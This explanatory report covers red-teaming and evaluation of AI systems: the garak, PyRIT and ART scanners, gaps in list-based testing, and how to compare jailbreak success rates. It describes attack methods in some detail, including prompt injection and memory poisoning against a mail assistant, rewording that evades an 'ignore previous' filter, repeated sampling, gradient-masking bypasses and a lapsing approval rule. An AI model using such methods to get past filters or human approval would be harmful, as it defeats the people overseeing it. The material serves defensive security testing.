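Three free tools can run much of this work. NVIDIA's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT are mainly for language models, while the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is mainly for models like the fraud classifier.

NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes more than 190 "probes" in version 0.18.0. A generator connects garak to the system, a probe sends prompts designed to cause one kind of failure, and a detector checks each response for it. Optional "buffs" rewrite the prompts first, for example by translating them. For the mail assistant, the tester would probably have to write a detector that reads the mail server's log, because the response may not show that an invoice was forwarded.

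Each garak probe has tags that link it to entries on lists such as OWASP's LLM Top 10 and CWE. A tester can use the tag `owasp:llm01` to run only the probes for prompt injection. A probe can have more than one tag. In AVID's example, a probe that checks whether a model will reproduce a harmless file used for testing antivirus software is tagged as both an information leak and an adversarial example, so one result can fill two rows of a report. The OWASP tag in NVIDIA's example does not include a year, and OWASP gave most of its LLM numbers new meanings in 2026, so the report should state the edition. Tags also show only what a probe is meant to test, not how thoroughly it tests it.

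A garak result of 840/840 means that the tool found no failure in 840 responses. By default it collects five responses to each prompt, so these come from only 168 prompts. Treating the responses as independent would give an upper bound of 0.36% on the failure rate, but counting each prompt once gives 1.8%. According to NVIDIA's *CLI reference for garak*, the tool can calculate confidence intervals with a bootstrap, a method that repeatedly draws new samples from the recorded results. A plain bootstrap can't give a useful interval for a perfect score, because every new sample is also perfect.

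Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* divides a test into a scenario, a target and a configuration. The scenario combines attack strategies, a set of starting prompts and a scoring method, and the target is the system under test. PyRIT can also run attacks over many turns of a conversation, which the 300 single e-mails do not include. Its scenarios have names such as Jailbreak, Leakage and Scam instead of OWASP numbers, so a tester who needs a report by list entry will probably have to match the scenarios to the entries by hand.

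PyRIT often uses another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. *PyRIT Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, points out that the verdicts can therefore vary from run to run. A tester should read a sample of the verdicts, particularly if the pass mark is zero, because one wrong verdict would then change the outcome.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) groups its attacks into evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference, according to its documentation. These classes are close to those in NIST's taxonomy, so they are easy to match to a list. ART accepts tabular data as well as images and audio, so it can attack a fraud classifier. But the tester still has to program the limits on what a thief can do, such as being unable to change the account's age.

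### What querying the model cannot settle

Some entries concern what happened before the model went into use. Suppose the bank wants to know whether a gang has already tampered with the classifier's training so that it approves suspicious payments at an obscure merchant. A tester could submit the same suspicious payment at each of 40,000 merchants and record where it is approved. Many of those merchants would be honest shops that the model correctly treats as low-risk, and the results alone would not distinguish them from the one the gang chose. The trigger might also combine a merchant with a certain amount, and the search could then miss it.

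Like Barreno and colleagues, OWASP recommends checking the model against a fixed set of examples. This can reveal broad damage, but it will reveal a backdoor only if the examples include its trigger. The bank's records are more useful because they show when payments to the merchant began, whether they came from a small group of new accounts, and who labelled them. The bank can also retrain a copy of the classifier with some invented payments added and measure how many it takes to build up trust in a merchant. This test shows how easily a gang could poison the model, but not whether a gang has already done so.

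Supply chain attacks are even harder to detect by querying the model, because a model file with hidden commands may still classify every payment correctly. In *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Chris Anley of the security company NCC Group recommends treating a downloaded model like downloaded software, by verifying its source, using cryptographic signatures and scanning for malware.

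| Entry | What queries can show | What else the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data poisoning | Whether the model still refuses known kinds of fraud | The origin of the records, and who labelled or changed them |
| Supply chain | Very little | The source, signature and scan results of each model file and library |
| Membership inference | How confident the model is about each record | The list of training records, to check the guesses |
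| Excessive permissions | Whether the assistant misused a permission during the test | The settings of the assistant's account |

A company can pass an inspection on its paperwork even if its model is vulnerable. HITRUST, which certifies security programmes, requires a company to evaluate at least every six months whether its training data needs further measures against evasion and poisoning. The company must document the evaluation and carry out any measures it considers necessary. An assessor can confirm the dates and documents, but a company that wrongly decides it needs no further measures could still comply.

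The bank can look at its own records, but the employer with the mail assistant has to ask the supplier for evidence, such as the results of an independent audit. If the supplier refuses, the test report should list poisoning as untested. OWASP advises testers of agents to treat such gaps as findings, so that a buyer does not mistake an entry nobody could check for one the system passed.

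## How much can a test built on a list miss?

Coverage is the share of a stated set of weaknesses or attacks that a test exercises, so a percentage means little unless the test report names the set. A supplier that runs one test for each of the ten entries on OWASP's list for language models can truthfully report 100% coverage. The same ten tests might exercise a tenth of the techniques in ATLAS, and nobody knows what share they cover of the attacks that would work on the product.

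### Ten tests, several percentages

Suppose that each of the ten tests uses one ATLAS technique and that no two tests use the same one.

| Set | Size | Share covered by ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Entries on OWASP's LLM list | 10 | 100% |
| ATLAS techniques, September 2025 | 66 | 15% |
| ATLAS techniques, November 2025 | 84 | 12% |
| ATLAS techniques, May 2026 | about 101 | 10% |
| ATLAS techniques and sub-techniques, May 2026 | about 170 | 6% |

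The September count comes from MITRE and both May counts from CyberDefenders. The November count comes from *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), which compares threat catalogues with what insurers cover. The supplier's coverage of ATLAS fell from 15% to 10% in eight months, although neither the tests nor the product changed. *AppSec Core* (2026), which maps security documents to a common set of objectives, counts 278 items in ATLAS, presumably because it includes more than techniques. By that count, the ten tests cover less than 4%.

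The 10% figure could be too low, because one test can use several techniques. An e-mail that makes the mail assistant forward invoices uses at least two, prompt injection and misuse of a tool, so ten tests could cover 20 or 30 techniques. The figure could also be too high, because prompt injection counts as covered after one malicious e-mail, which tests only a small part of it.

Many ATLAS techniques do not apply to a given product, and the supplier may reasonably leave those out. If 40 of the 101 remained, the ten tests would cover 25% of them. The supplier's choice of what to exclude therefore affects the percentage, so the test report should list the excluded techniques and give the reasons.

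No such calculation is possible for the set of all attacks, because every rewording of a malicious e-mail is arguably a new one.

Some researchers state the limits of their coverage figures clearly. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) uses the ACE benchmark, whose attacks represent 11 of 25 categories from two OWASP documents and partly cover three more. "Represented" means only that at least one kind of attack in the benchmark falls under the category. One kind of attack can count towards as many as four categories, so the 11 categories may be represented by fewer than 11 kinds of attack.

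MITRE has met the same problem with ATT&CK. Organisations often mark on a chart which techniques their detection rules cover. In a case study of 144 rules for Windows security logs, MITRE found that this kind of chart does not show how deep or how good the detection is.

A test built on a list can miss a flaw because the flaw is not on the list, because the tester tried only a weak attack on a listed flaw, because the flaw arises from a combination of entries, or because it lies in the design of the particular system. A longer list mainly helps with the first problem.

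### Flaws that are not on the list

The gaps are easiest to see for AI agents, which have changed faster than the lists. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks on a three-point scale against each of 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. OWASP's agentic security project had the highest coverage, at 65.3%, and five threats had no coverage in any framework. Coverage was weakest for non-determinism (the same request can lead an agent to different actions) and data leakage.

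The 65.3% figure probably overstates OWASP's coverage. It seems to be the average score divided by the maximum of 3, which would make OWASP's average about 1.96. If the lowest possible score is 1, a document that covered nothing would still get 33%, and OWASP's coverage measured from the bottom of the scale would be about 48%. This reading fits the paper's other finding, that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category of threat.

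The choice of threats also affects the result. Nguyen and colleagues had a generative model propose about 1,700 threats, which a certified specialist in agentic AI reviewed. They required the model to explain why each threat differed from known risks to single systems. This left out much of what the older frameworks cover best, so low scores were to be expected. The study is good evidence that the frameworks contain little about cooperating agents, but the percentages would change with a different list of threats.

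A test built on a list can also miss a flaw that only partly matches the list's entries. *MCP-38* (2026) lists 38 threats to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools. One is the "rug pull", in which a tool changes its behaviour after an agent has started using it. According to the paper, this threat falls under several entries on OWASP's agentic list but matches none precisely. A tester could cover all of those entries with other attacks and never try a rug pull.

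Publishers fill such gaps, but with some delay. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition of its attack taxonomy, open for comment until 18 December. The draft focuses on agents and indexes attacks on them separately. Many of these attacks will have worked for some time before NIST numbers them in the final edition.

### Listed flaws and weak attacks

An entry counts as covered whether the tester tried a feeble attack or an excellent one. The first hands-on comparison of free scanners for language models shows how much this matters. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval against four models, with about 5,000 prompts in all. All four scanners test for jailbreaks:

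| Scanner | Jailbreak prompts | Success against GPT-4o | Success against Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 55% | 39% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 49% | 45% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 9% | 7% |
| Giskard | 90 | 8% | 10% |

A supplier testing GPT-4o would have reported that about one jailbreak in 12 worked if it used Giskard, and more than half if it used garak.

Some of the difference comes from the evaluator, the part of a scanner that decides whether an attack succeeded. Brokman and colleagues labelled more than 1,000 responses by hand and found that garak's error rate in detecting successful attacks could reach 37%. In one example, a scanner treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although the model had written that it was willing to produce unethical content.

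Evaluator errors do not explain the whole gap, however. For jailbreaks on GPT-4o, the margin of error was about 17 percentage points for garak and 3 for Giskard. Applying both margins to narrow the gap as much as possible still leaves garak with a success rate of 38% and Giskard with 11%, so garak's jailbreak prompts were probably stronger.

The scanners also differed in the kinds of attack they ran. Only PyRIT measured attacks that unfold over several turns of a conversation, so a tester who used any of the other three would have had no result for them. In a small sample of 20 attempts, these attacks succeeded against GPT-4o nine times (45%), compared with 9% for PyRIT's single prompts.

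These figures describe tools and models from 2024, and all the tools have changed since. A newer study from the same company, Fujitsu, found that the evaluator was still a problem. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three models and collected about 23,000 responses. Garak's own evaluators, which mostly search for certain words or patterns, judged the responses, and so did a language model with general instructions for recognising a successful attack. The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of the responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six.

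Disagreement was highest in the category "misleading", at 97% of responses. According to *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025), garak has 33 categories, most with one to five probes, and "misleading" has only one. A tick for that category in a report would therefore depend on a single probe and on who judged the answers.

Erez and colleagues used another language model as the reference and checked it against human labels. Their method raised the accuracy of the verdicts from 72% to 89%. They estimate that the choice of evaluator can move a reported score by as much as 33% in either direction. For a buyer, the more worrying errors are successful attacks that an evaluator records as failures, because the system is then reported as passing even though it has the flaw and the tester ran the right attack. Brokman and colleagues propose that a scanner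 should not qualify for detecting a set of vulnerabilities, even if its test suite includes them, when its evaluator is too inaccurate on them. That definition of coverage would be stricter and more useful than the one most reports use.

A test built on a list can also miss attacks that are worded differently. For *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) built small programs that imitate language-model applications with different defences. One had a filter that refuses any request matching one of eight patterns, such as "ignore previous". With the original attacks, the scanner found no jailbreaks or leaked system prompts in this program. Maiorano then had a language model write 300 rewordings that kept the purpose of each attack but avoided its telltale words. The share of attacks the filter blocked fell by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and by 25 for system-prompt leaks.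 An attacker who knew the eight patterns could presumably avoid them all.

Another of Maiorano's targets had no such filter, only limits on use, including a maximum of five requests per second. Jailbreaks could get through by design, yet the scanner reported none, compared with 12 findings on the target without defences. Maiorano attributes these false negatives to the rate limit, which cut off the scanner's requests. An attacker who sent one request per second would have stayed under the limit. The targets were simple stand-ins, so the results are weak evidence about real products, but any scanner that sends requests quickly could miss jailbreaks for the same reason.

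### Combinations of entries

In the Microsoft case in ATLAS, separate tests of extraction and evasion could have missed the attack that combined them. Testers can't try every combination, because the 101 techniques in ATLAS form 5,050 pairs and almost a million ordered sequences of three different techniques.

Even sound testing practice can hide an attack that combines several steps. In the test of the mail assistant, the tester restores the assistant's memory after every e-mail. Suppose an attacker sends an e-mail that plants a false note in that memory, saying that an outside address belongs to the accounts department, and a week later e-mails again to ask the assistant to send the invoices to accounts. Neither e-mail would achieve anything in the test, because the note would be erased before the second one arrived.

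*MCP-38* notes a similar gap in the frameworks it reviews, which do not address attack paths made up of several tool calls. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends chaining ATLAS techniques. In one example, the tester plants hidden instructions in the documents a system searches, uses a jailbreak to get the agent to do more than it should, and then misuses a tool to reach a database. The surrounding steps, such as stealing a password, come from ATT&CK. To choose among a million possible chains, the tester has to know how the system's parts are connected.

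### Flaws in one system's design

Suppose the bank blocks a card after three refusals, but its website and phone app count refusals separately. A thief then gets six tries instead of three, or more if shop terminals have their own counter. The classifier and each counter are working correctly. Someone could later file the problem under a general entry about limiting attempts, but that entry would not have led the tester to compare the two counters.

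Nguyen and colleagues describe a flaw of this kind in systems where people approve an agent's actions. If requests go through automatically after two hours without an answer, an attacker can submit one on a Friday evening, and it will take effect before anyone reviews it on Monday. A tester could send the agent thousands of malicious prompts without finding this flaw, but would see it within a few minutes of reading the approval rules.

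### Starting from the parts of a system

The computer-security specialist Gary McGraw and colleagues at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning proposed looking for risks in a different place. Their method, architectural risk analysis, starts from the design of a system and asks what could go wrong in each part, whether or not anybody has published an attack on it. McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020), in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, divide a generic system into nine components:

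1. raw data in the world
2. the assembly of a dataset
3. the datasets
4. the learning algorithm
5. evaluation
6. inputs
7. the model
8. the inference algorithm, which applies the model to inputs
9. outputs

They identify 78 risks, and at least two of them would be hard to find on a list of attacks. One is looping, in which a model's output returns as its input. The paper repeats a rumour that Google Translate once learned from web pages that it had itself translated. The bank's classifier could have a less obvious version of this problem. When it refuses an honest payment, the bank may never learn that the payment was honest. If next month's training data include only completed payments, the classifier gets no chance to correct the mistake. This can happen without an attacker, but a gang that once got the classifier to refuse payments to a rival's shop would benefit for months.

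Encoding integrity is the other example. People convert and filter data before training, and a model can learn from traces of that processing instead of from the thing it should recognise. Suppose the bank's fraud cases come from the complaints department, whose software rounds every amount to whole euros, while the honest payments come from a system that keeps the cents. The classifier could learn that round amounts are suspicious, and a thief would get more payments approved by spending €199.37 instead of €200. A test for evasion might reveal this trick by chance, but only someone who examined how the dataset was built would know why it works and how to stop it.

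McGraw and colleagues criticize the field for chasing one published attack after another. They compare this to the "penetrate and patch" approach of early software security, when people found and fixed individual bugs without asking why programs had so many. Although they rank adversarial examples (evasion) first in their own top ten, they warn that the attention given to them may be disproportionate and swamp other important risks.

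The paper's alternative has weaknesses too. Its 78 risks are themselves a list, which the paper calls "somewhat dauntingly large". The list dates from January 2020, and because it is derived from reasoning about a generic system, it does not show which risks cause the most harm in practice. None of the diagram's nine components is a tool that the model can use or a permission it holds, so someone who applied the diagram unchanged to the mail assistant could overlook the assistant's ability to send e-mail. The method handles this better than the list does, because an analyst can add a box for the tool and ask the same questions again. The paper says that every design deserves its own analysis and offers this one as a starting point.

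The analysis also requires access, so the employer who rents the mail assistant can draw only the parts on its own side.

### Do lists steer testers' attention?

A list could draw testers towards its entries and away from everything else. The available evidence is indirect. In 2024 all four scanners tested for jailbreaks, but only one measured attacks over several turns. Maiorano's 17 probes cover five of the ten entries on OWASP's 2025 LLM list. A scanner can test all five by sending requests to an application from outside. Such requests reveal little about supply chain vulnerabilities or poisoning, and testing improper output handling requires a second program to receive the model's answers.

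Automated testing favours attacks that are easy to automate. The list may not be the cause, because toolmakers would probably have started with those attacks anyway. But a label such as "OWASP-based" can hide the imbalance, since a buyer is likely to assume that the tests cover all ten entries.

In a company's published commitments, a scanner can also replace the search for new risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades what AI companies promise to do about serious risks, and it gave NVIDIA 0% for open-ended red-teaming by outsiders. NVIDIA's framework describes garak, which tries known types of attack, but the criterion requires qualified experts who look for risks that nobody has considered before. NVIDIA writes that garak's coverage far exceeds what manual methods can achieve. That is true of the number of variations a scanner can try, but no number of variations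 on known attacks will reveal an approval rule that lapses on a Friday evening. The grade is based on the published framework, so NVIDIA may do more than it describes there.

Lists may also help teams notice risks they would otherwise miss. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, recommended in April 2026 that teams assess MITRE's ATLAS for threat modelling. In its experience, teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise, whereas the usual complaint is that lists cause box-ticking. The evidence is one firm's impression, but it fits the 2020 interviews, in which most organisations knew little about attacks on models.

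None of these studies compares testers who have a list with testers who work freely, so they cannot settle the question. Researchers could test it with a fairly simple controlled experiment. They could plant 20 flaws in identical copies of the mail assistant, ten that match entries on a list and ten that don't, then randomly assign teams to work with or without the list and give each team three days. Comparing how many unlisted flaws the two groups found would give an estimate of how many the list caused testers to miss, and comparing the listed flaws would show how much it helped.

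The experiment's result would probably depend on the testers' experience. A newcomer without a list may find very few vulnerabilities, listed or unlisted, while an expert with a list may already know its entries and lose time documenting them one by one. The experiment should therefore include both groups, and a finding about one should not be used to decide how the other works.

### Using a list as a minimum

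Supporters of lists can accept most of these criticisms because they recommend a list only as a minimum, which is how OWASP describes its web Top 10. Testers still have to decide what to add to the list.

*STRIDE-AI* (2026) points out that ATLAS catalogues techniques but has no workflow for assessing a system, and that the OWASP LLM list identifies vulnerabilities but has no method that covers a system's life cycle. The paper proposes threat modelling to fill the gap. A team describes the system, works out who might attack it and draws an attack tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it below.

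For the mail assistant, the top of the tree might be the theft of the invoices. The tree would need branches for the outgoing e-mail, the image link, and a false note in the assistant's memory that someone uses later. The team can use the list to check that it has not forgotten a branch. The tree handles combinations better than the list alone because it shows which entries belong together, but it can include only routes that somebody on the team thinks of.

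Open-ended testing is meant to find what list-based tests miss. An employer with ten days for testing might reserve three for someone who has read the design and is allowed to attack the assistant in any way, including through its approval rules and settings. It makes sense for this tester to be someone who did not write the list-based tests, and to start before seeing their results. If the tester finds a flaw that could occur elsewhere, the employer can add it to its own list and repeat the test after every update.

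Testing without a list cannot replace list-based testing, because its coverage is even harder to state. If an expert spends three days testing the assistant and finds nothing, the employer still doesn't know whether the expert tried an attack through a calendar invitation. The tester should keep a log of the attacks they tried, and the entries on a shared list are a convenient way to organise it.

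## Can two systems tested against the same list be compared?

Two suppliers that test against the same list at least use the same names for attacks. Their numbers are usually not comparable, because a success rate also depends on the threat model, the test cases, the number of attempts, the rule for success and the judge that applies the rule. Suppose an employer is choosing between two mail assistants, and both suppliers report a result for Prompt Injection on OWASP's LLM list:

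| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A stranger who can only send e-mail | A worker who types straight into the assistant |
| Test cases | 300 new e-mails | 50 published attacks |
| Attempts | One for each e-mail | Up to 50 for each attack |
| Success | A message leaves the company | The assistant agrees to a forbidden request |
| Judge | A script that reads the mail server's log | Another language model |
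| Attack success rate | 2% | 64% |

The number of attempts could fully explain why Assistant A looks much safer, and any of the other rows could explain part of the difference.

### One attempt or fifty

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked goals, that a stated rule counts as successful. Supplier A counted attempts. Supplier B counted goals, and recorded a success as soon as one of the 50 attempts worked. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 minus the chance that all of them fail:

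1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 2%, it grows quickly:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 200 | 98% |

The two suppliers could be selling the same assistant. The first figure is the useful one if the mail filter blocks a sender after one suspicious message, and the second if a stranger can keep writing from new addresses.

A buyer can't simply convert one figure into the other, because an average of 2% can arise in different ways. Here are three invented sets of 100 goals:

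| Chance of success per attempt | Average after one attempt | Average after 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% for every goal | 2% | 64% |
| 10% for 20 goals, zero for the rest | 2% | 20% |
| 100% for two goals, zero for the rest | 2% | 2% |

In the last case, the attacker gains nothing by trying again. A supplier that wants its figures to be reusable should publish the result of every attempt on every goal, not just the average.

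Published research contains the same mismatch. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine an earlier study of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat. One method, GCG, searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request. The other, generation exploitation, keeps the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words. The earlier study reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for generation exploitation. But it collected one response per request for GCG and 392 for generation exploitation (eight at each of 49 settings), from which a scoring model picked the most promising. With 392 attempts, even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once.

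Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 49 responses at every setting and found that most of the method's apparent effectiveness came from repeated attempts. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, where responses are most random. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of none.

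They also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a high temperature and without any jailbreak. The model complied at least once with 83% of them. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, which also allowed about 50 attempts, the best method reached 88% on this model and most of the others reached less than 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but researchers who propose a new attack should show that it works better than repeating the same request 50 times.

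### Two conditions for a valid comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues, all at Microsoft, treat a success rate as an estimate, like the survival rate in a drug trial. The employer wants to know how the assistant will stand up to future e-mails, just as doctors want to know how the drug will work for future patients. A comparison of two such estimates is sound if it meets two conditions.

One is conceptual coherence, which means the quantities being estimated must be worth comparing. It makes no sense to compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, however many patients took part. Comparing results from one attempt with results from 392 is the same mistake. To avoid it, testers should write down a threat model that specifies the attacker's likely goals, exactly what counts as success, and the conditions, such as access and number of attempts. The two mail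 assistant suppliers differ on all three, so running more trials would not make their results comparable.

The other condition, measurement validity, is that the reported rates measure those quantities accurately. Both the test cases and the judge can make the rates inaccurate.

The 160 requests are an example of poor test cases. Their compilers meant them to violate the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. In the political activities category, the compilers reported a success rate above 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two plainly acceptable requests. A model that answered all ten would get a bad score mostly for answering requests that don't clearly violate the policy.

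Judges make two kinds of error: they miss successful attacks, and they count failed ones as successes. If t is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, f the share of failed attacks it wrongly counts, and α the true success rate, then on average:

reported rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks really succeed half the time against both systems and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The reported rates still differ by 14 percentage points. These values of t and f produce their result:

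| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Successful attacks recognised (t) | 76% | 90% |
| Failed attacks counted as successes (f) | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

Changing the judge has reversed a ranking in practice. In another cited study, a judge based on fixed rules put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT was the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%, so a buyer would have picked a different model depending on the judge.

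Giving both systems the same test and the same judge is therefore not enough for a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each system and, where they differ a lot, correcting the rates. A fair comparison can also use different tests. Comparing an English and a French assistant, for example, requires different test cases but the same definition of success.

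These conditions apply only to comparing rates. If one e-mail causes the invoices to leak, the employer has a problem to fix, whatever the rate.

### The strongest case: image classifiers

Researchers have come closest to comparable numbers in one narrow field, the evasion of image classifiers. More than 3,000 papers had already appeared on the subject, but it was often unclear which defences worked and which only made the usual attacks fail. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard with a single standard test.

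Its main ranking uses CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs in ten classes. Every pixel has three colour values from 0 to 255. The attacker knows the whole model and may change each value by at most 8, a limit written as ε = 8/255 when the values are scaled to between 0 and 1. The score is robust accuracy, the share of photographs that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

The test itself is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning by the tester:

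1. projected gradient descent with step sizes that adjust automatically
2. the same method with a different loss function
3. an attack that looks for the smallest change that turns the answer into a chosen wrong class
4. Square Attack, a black-box method that uses only the model's outputs

The attacks run in this order, each on the photographs that survived the earlier ones. A photograph counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail, so a defence cannot make up for a weakness against one by doing well against another. The score is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a fifth attack might succeed where these four failed.

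AutoAttack gave lower scores than the original papers for almost all the models. The paper introducing one defence reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack found 18.5%. Square Attack caused much of that drop, which is suspicious because an attack that sees only a model's outputs should not do better than one that sees the whole model. Croce and colleagues ran it again from 30 random starting points instead of one, and the score fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers a score by more than 0.2 percentage points.

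RobustBench made it possible to measure progress. An ordinary model with no defence gets 94.78% of the unaltered photographs right and 0% under attack. A well-known defence from 2018 scores 44.04% under attack. The best model in March 2021 scored 66.56%, and by April 2026 the top score was 73.71%, from a 2024 paper. No entry was newer than 2024, so either progress had slowed or researchers had stopped submitting.

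RobustBench scores are comparable partly because the benchmark covers a narrow range of models. It excludes three kinds that would need their own attacks: those whose gradients are zero, those that behave randomly, and those that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify something. Most language models, as people normally use them, would be excluded because they behave randomly. The ranking also compares finished models rather than training methods. The top model was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images, so its rank doesn't prove that its training method is the best.

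A buyer also needs to know how accurate a model is on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026), which still calls RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind, found that robust models remain less accurate than ordinary ones on such images, especially on harder datasets. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use. A bank, for example, could not use the ranking to choose a fraud classifier, because the ranking is based on small changes to images, not on tactics such as splitting a payment.

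### Why a fixed test stops working

A test also needs adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. The invented fraud classifier adds 0.5 to a payment's score for every €100. Suppose the bank now rounds each amount to the nearest €100 before calculating the score. Payments of €600 and €590 then get the same score, so the gradient for the amount is zero and doesn't show a standard attack whether to raise or lower the amount. The tester reports that the attack failed. But the classifier is hardly any safer, because reducing the payment from €600 to €549, which is rounded to €500, still lowers the score by 0.5.

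A tester who knows about the rounding can easily get past it by calculating the gradient as if the bank did not round, following it to a promising payment, and trying that payment on the real classifier. Researchers call this backward pass differentiable approximation.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner described how some defences had passed standard tests by hiding the gradient but failed against adaptive attacks, which are built for a particular defence. Researchers then began testing their own defences against adaptive attacks. According to Croce and colleagues, Florian Tramèr and colleagues found in 2020 that many of the newer defences still failed against adaptive attacks that their inventors had not tried. For language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks get past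 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

The leaderboard has felt the effect too. It lists two scores for each model, one from AutoAttack and one from the most successful attack known, and ranks by the second:

| Model | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Place by AutoAttack | Actual place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse (2024) | 75.28% | 73.10% | 1 | 2 |
| Stable Neural ODE (2021) | 71.28% | 64.20% | 5 | 16 |

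The attack that lowered MeanSparse's score used the approximation trick described above. MeanSparse lost first place in another RobustBench ranking in the same way, falling from 44.78% to 42.25%. The other model is a modified version of an earlier one, and attacks developed on the earlier model also worked on the modified version.

Adaptive attacks make a score more believable but harder to compare. A specialist may have spent three weeks attacking one model while nobody has tried to attack another, and the second will then look better. The best solution so far is to publish both a fixed-test score and an adaptive-attack score, as RobustBench does. Every model faces the same fixed test, and the adaptive score shows how far to trust the result. The supplier of a mail assistant could likewise report results on a standard set of e-mails separately from results after a few days of attacks of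 any kind, and state the number of days.

### MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, has tried to build a shared test of this kind for language models. *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes a draft version from October 2025. The tester first sends a model 1,200 plain requests from 12 categories of harm, such as violent crime and privacy, and another language model judges whether each answer is safe. An attack generator then rewrites every request with each of a set of jailbreak tactics, such as role-play or translation, and the same judge assesses the new answers. The main result is the "resilience gap", the share of safe answers before the attacks minus the share afterwards.

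Measuring each model with and without the attacks is a good idea because it separates a model that jailbreaks can break from one that answers harmful requests anyway. But the gap between the two scores can mislead on its own. A model that drops from 60% safe answers to 55% under attack has a gap of 5 points, while one that drops from 95% to 80% has a gap of 15 points but is much safer in both conditions. Goel and colleagues sensibly report both scores and the gap.

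They also give each model a grade, which depends on how its share of unsafe answers compares with that of a reference model. The percentages come from MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the results page:

| Grade | Unsafe answers, as a multiple of the reference model's | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | (fixed limit) | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | Up to 0.5 | Up to 7.7% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 | 7.7% to 23.1% |
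| Fair | 1.5 to 3 | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | 3 or more | 46.3% or more |

A model can therefore be graded "Good" even if more than a fifth of its answers are unsafe. If MLCommons chose a weaker reference model next time, other models would get better grades without having changed.

The team tested 39 text models with publicly available weights. Under attack, the average share of safe answers fell from 79.89% to 60.07%. Thirty-five models got a lower grade, six of them by two levels, and none did better than Good. In a smaller trial with five models that also accept images, the share fell from 83.25% to 57.98%.

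The judge's errors cast doubt on Goel and colleagues' claim that identical judges and grade bands ensure "strict comparability". On a test set of 921 items rewritten with the jailbreak tactics, the judge labelled 17.1% of the unsafe answers safe and 29.7% of the safe ones unsafe. At those error rates, a model that gave only safe answers would be scored as giving 29.7% unsafe answers and graded only Fair.

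The formula for judge errors gives a rough estimate of the effect on the average. The judge marked 39.93% of answers given under attack as unsafe. Setting t to 82.9% and f to 29.7% gives a true rate of about 19%, less than half the reported one. For the plain requests, the judge marked only 20.11% of answers as unsafe, which is below the 29.7% expected from false alarms alone if every answer were safe. So the judge must raise fewer false alarms on ordinary answers to plain requests than it did on the test set. If jailbreaks make it raise more, part of the 20-point gap comes from the judge and not from the models. The problem is smaller if the 921 items were harder to judge than typical answers, which they may have been. Goel and colleagues accept that the judge is not accurate enough for a full release, but argue that it gives a stable signal and that grading against a reference model compensates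 for some of the noise. Grading this way compensates only for errors that the judge makes equally often on every model.

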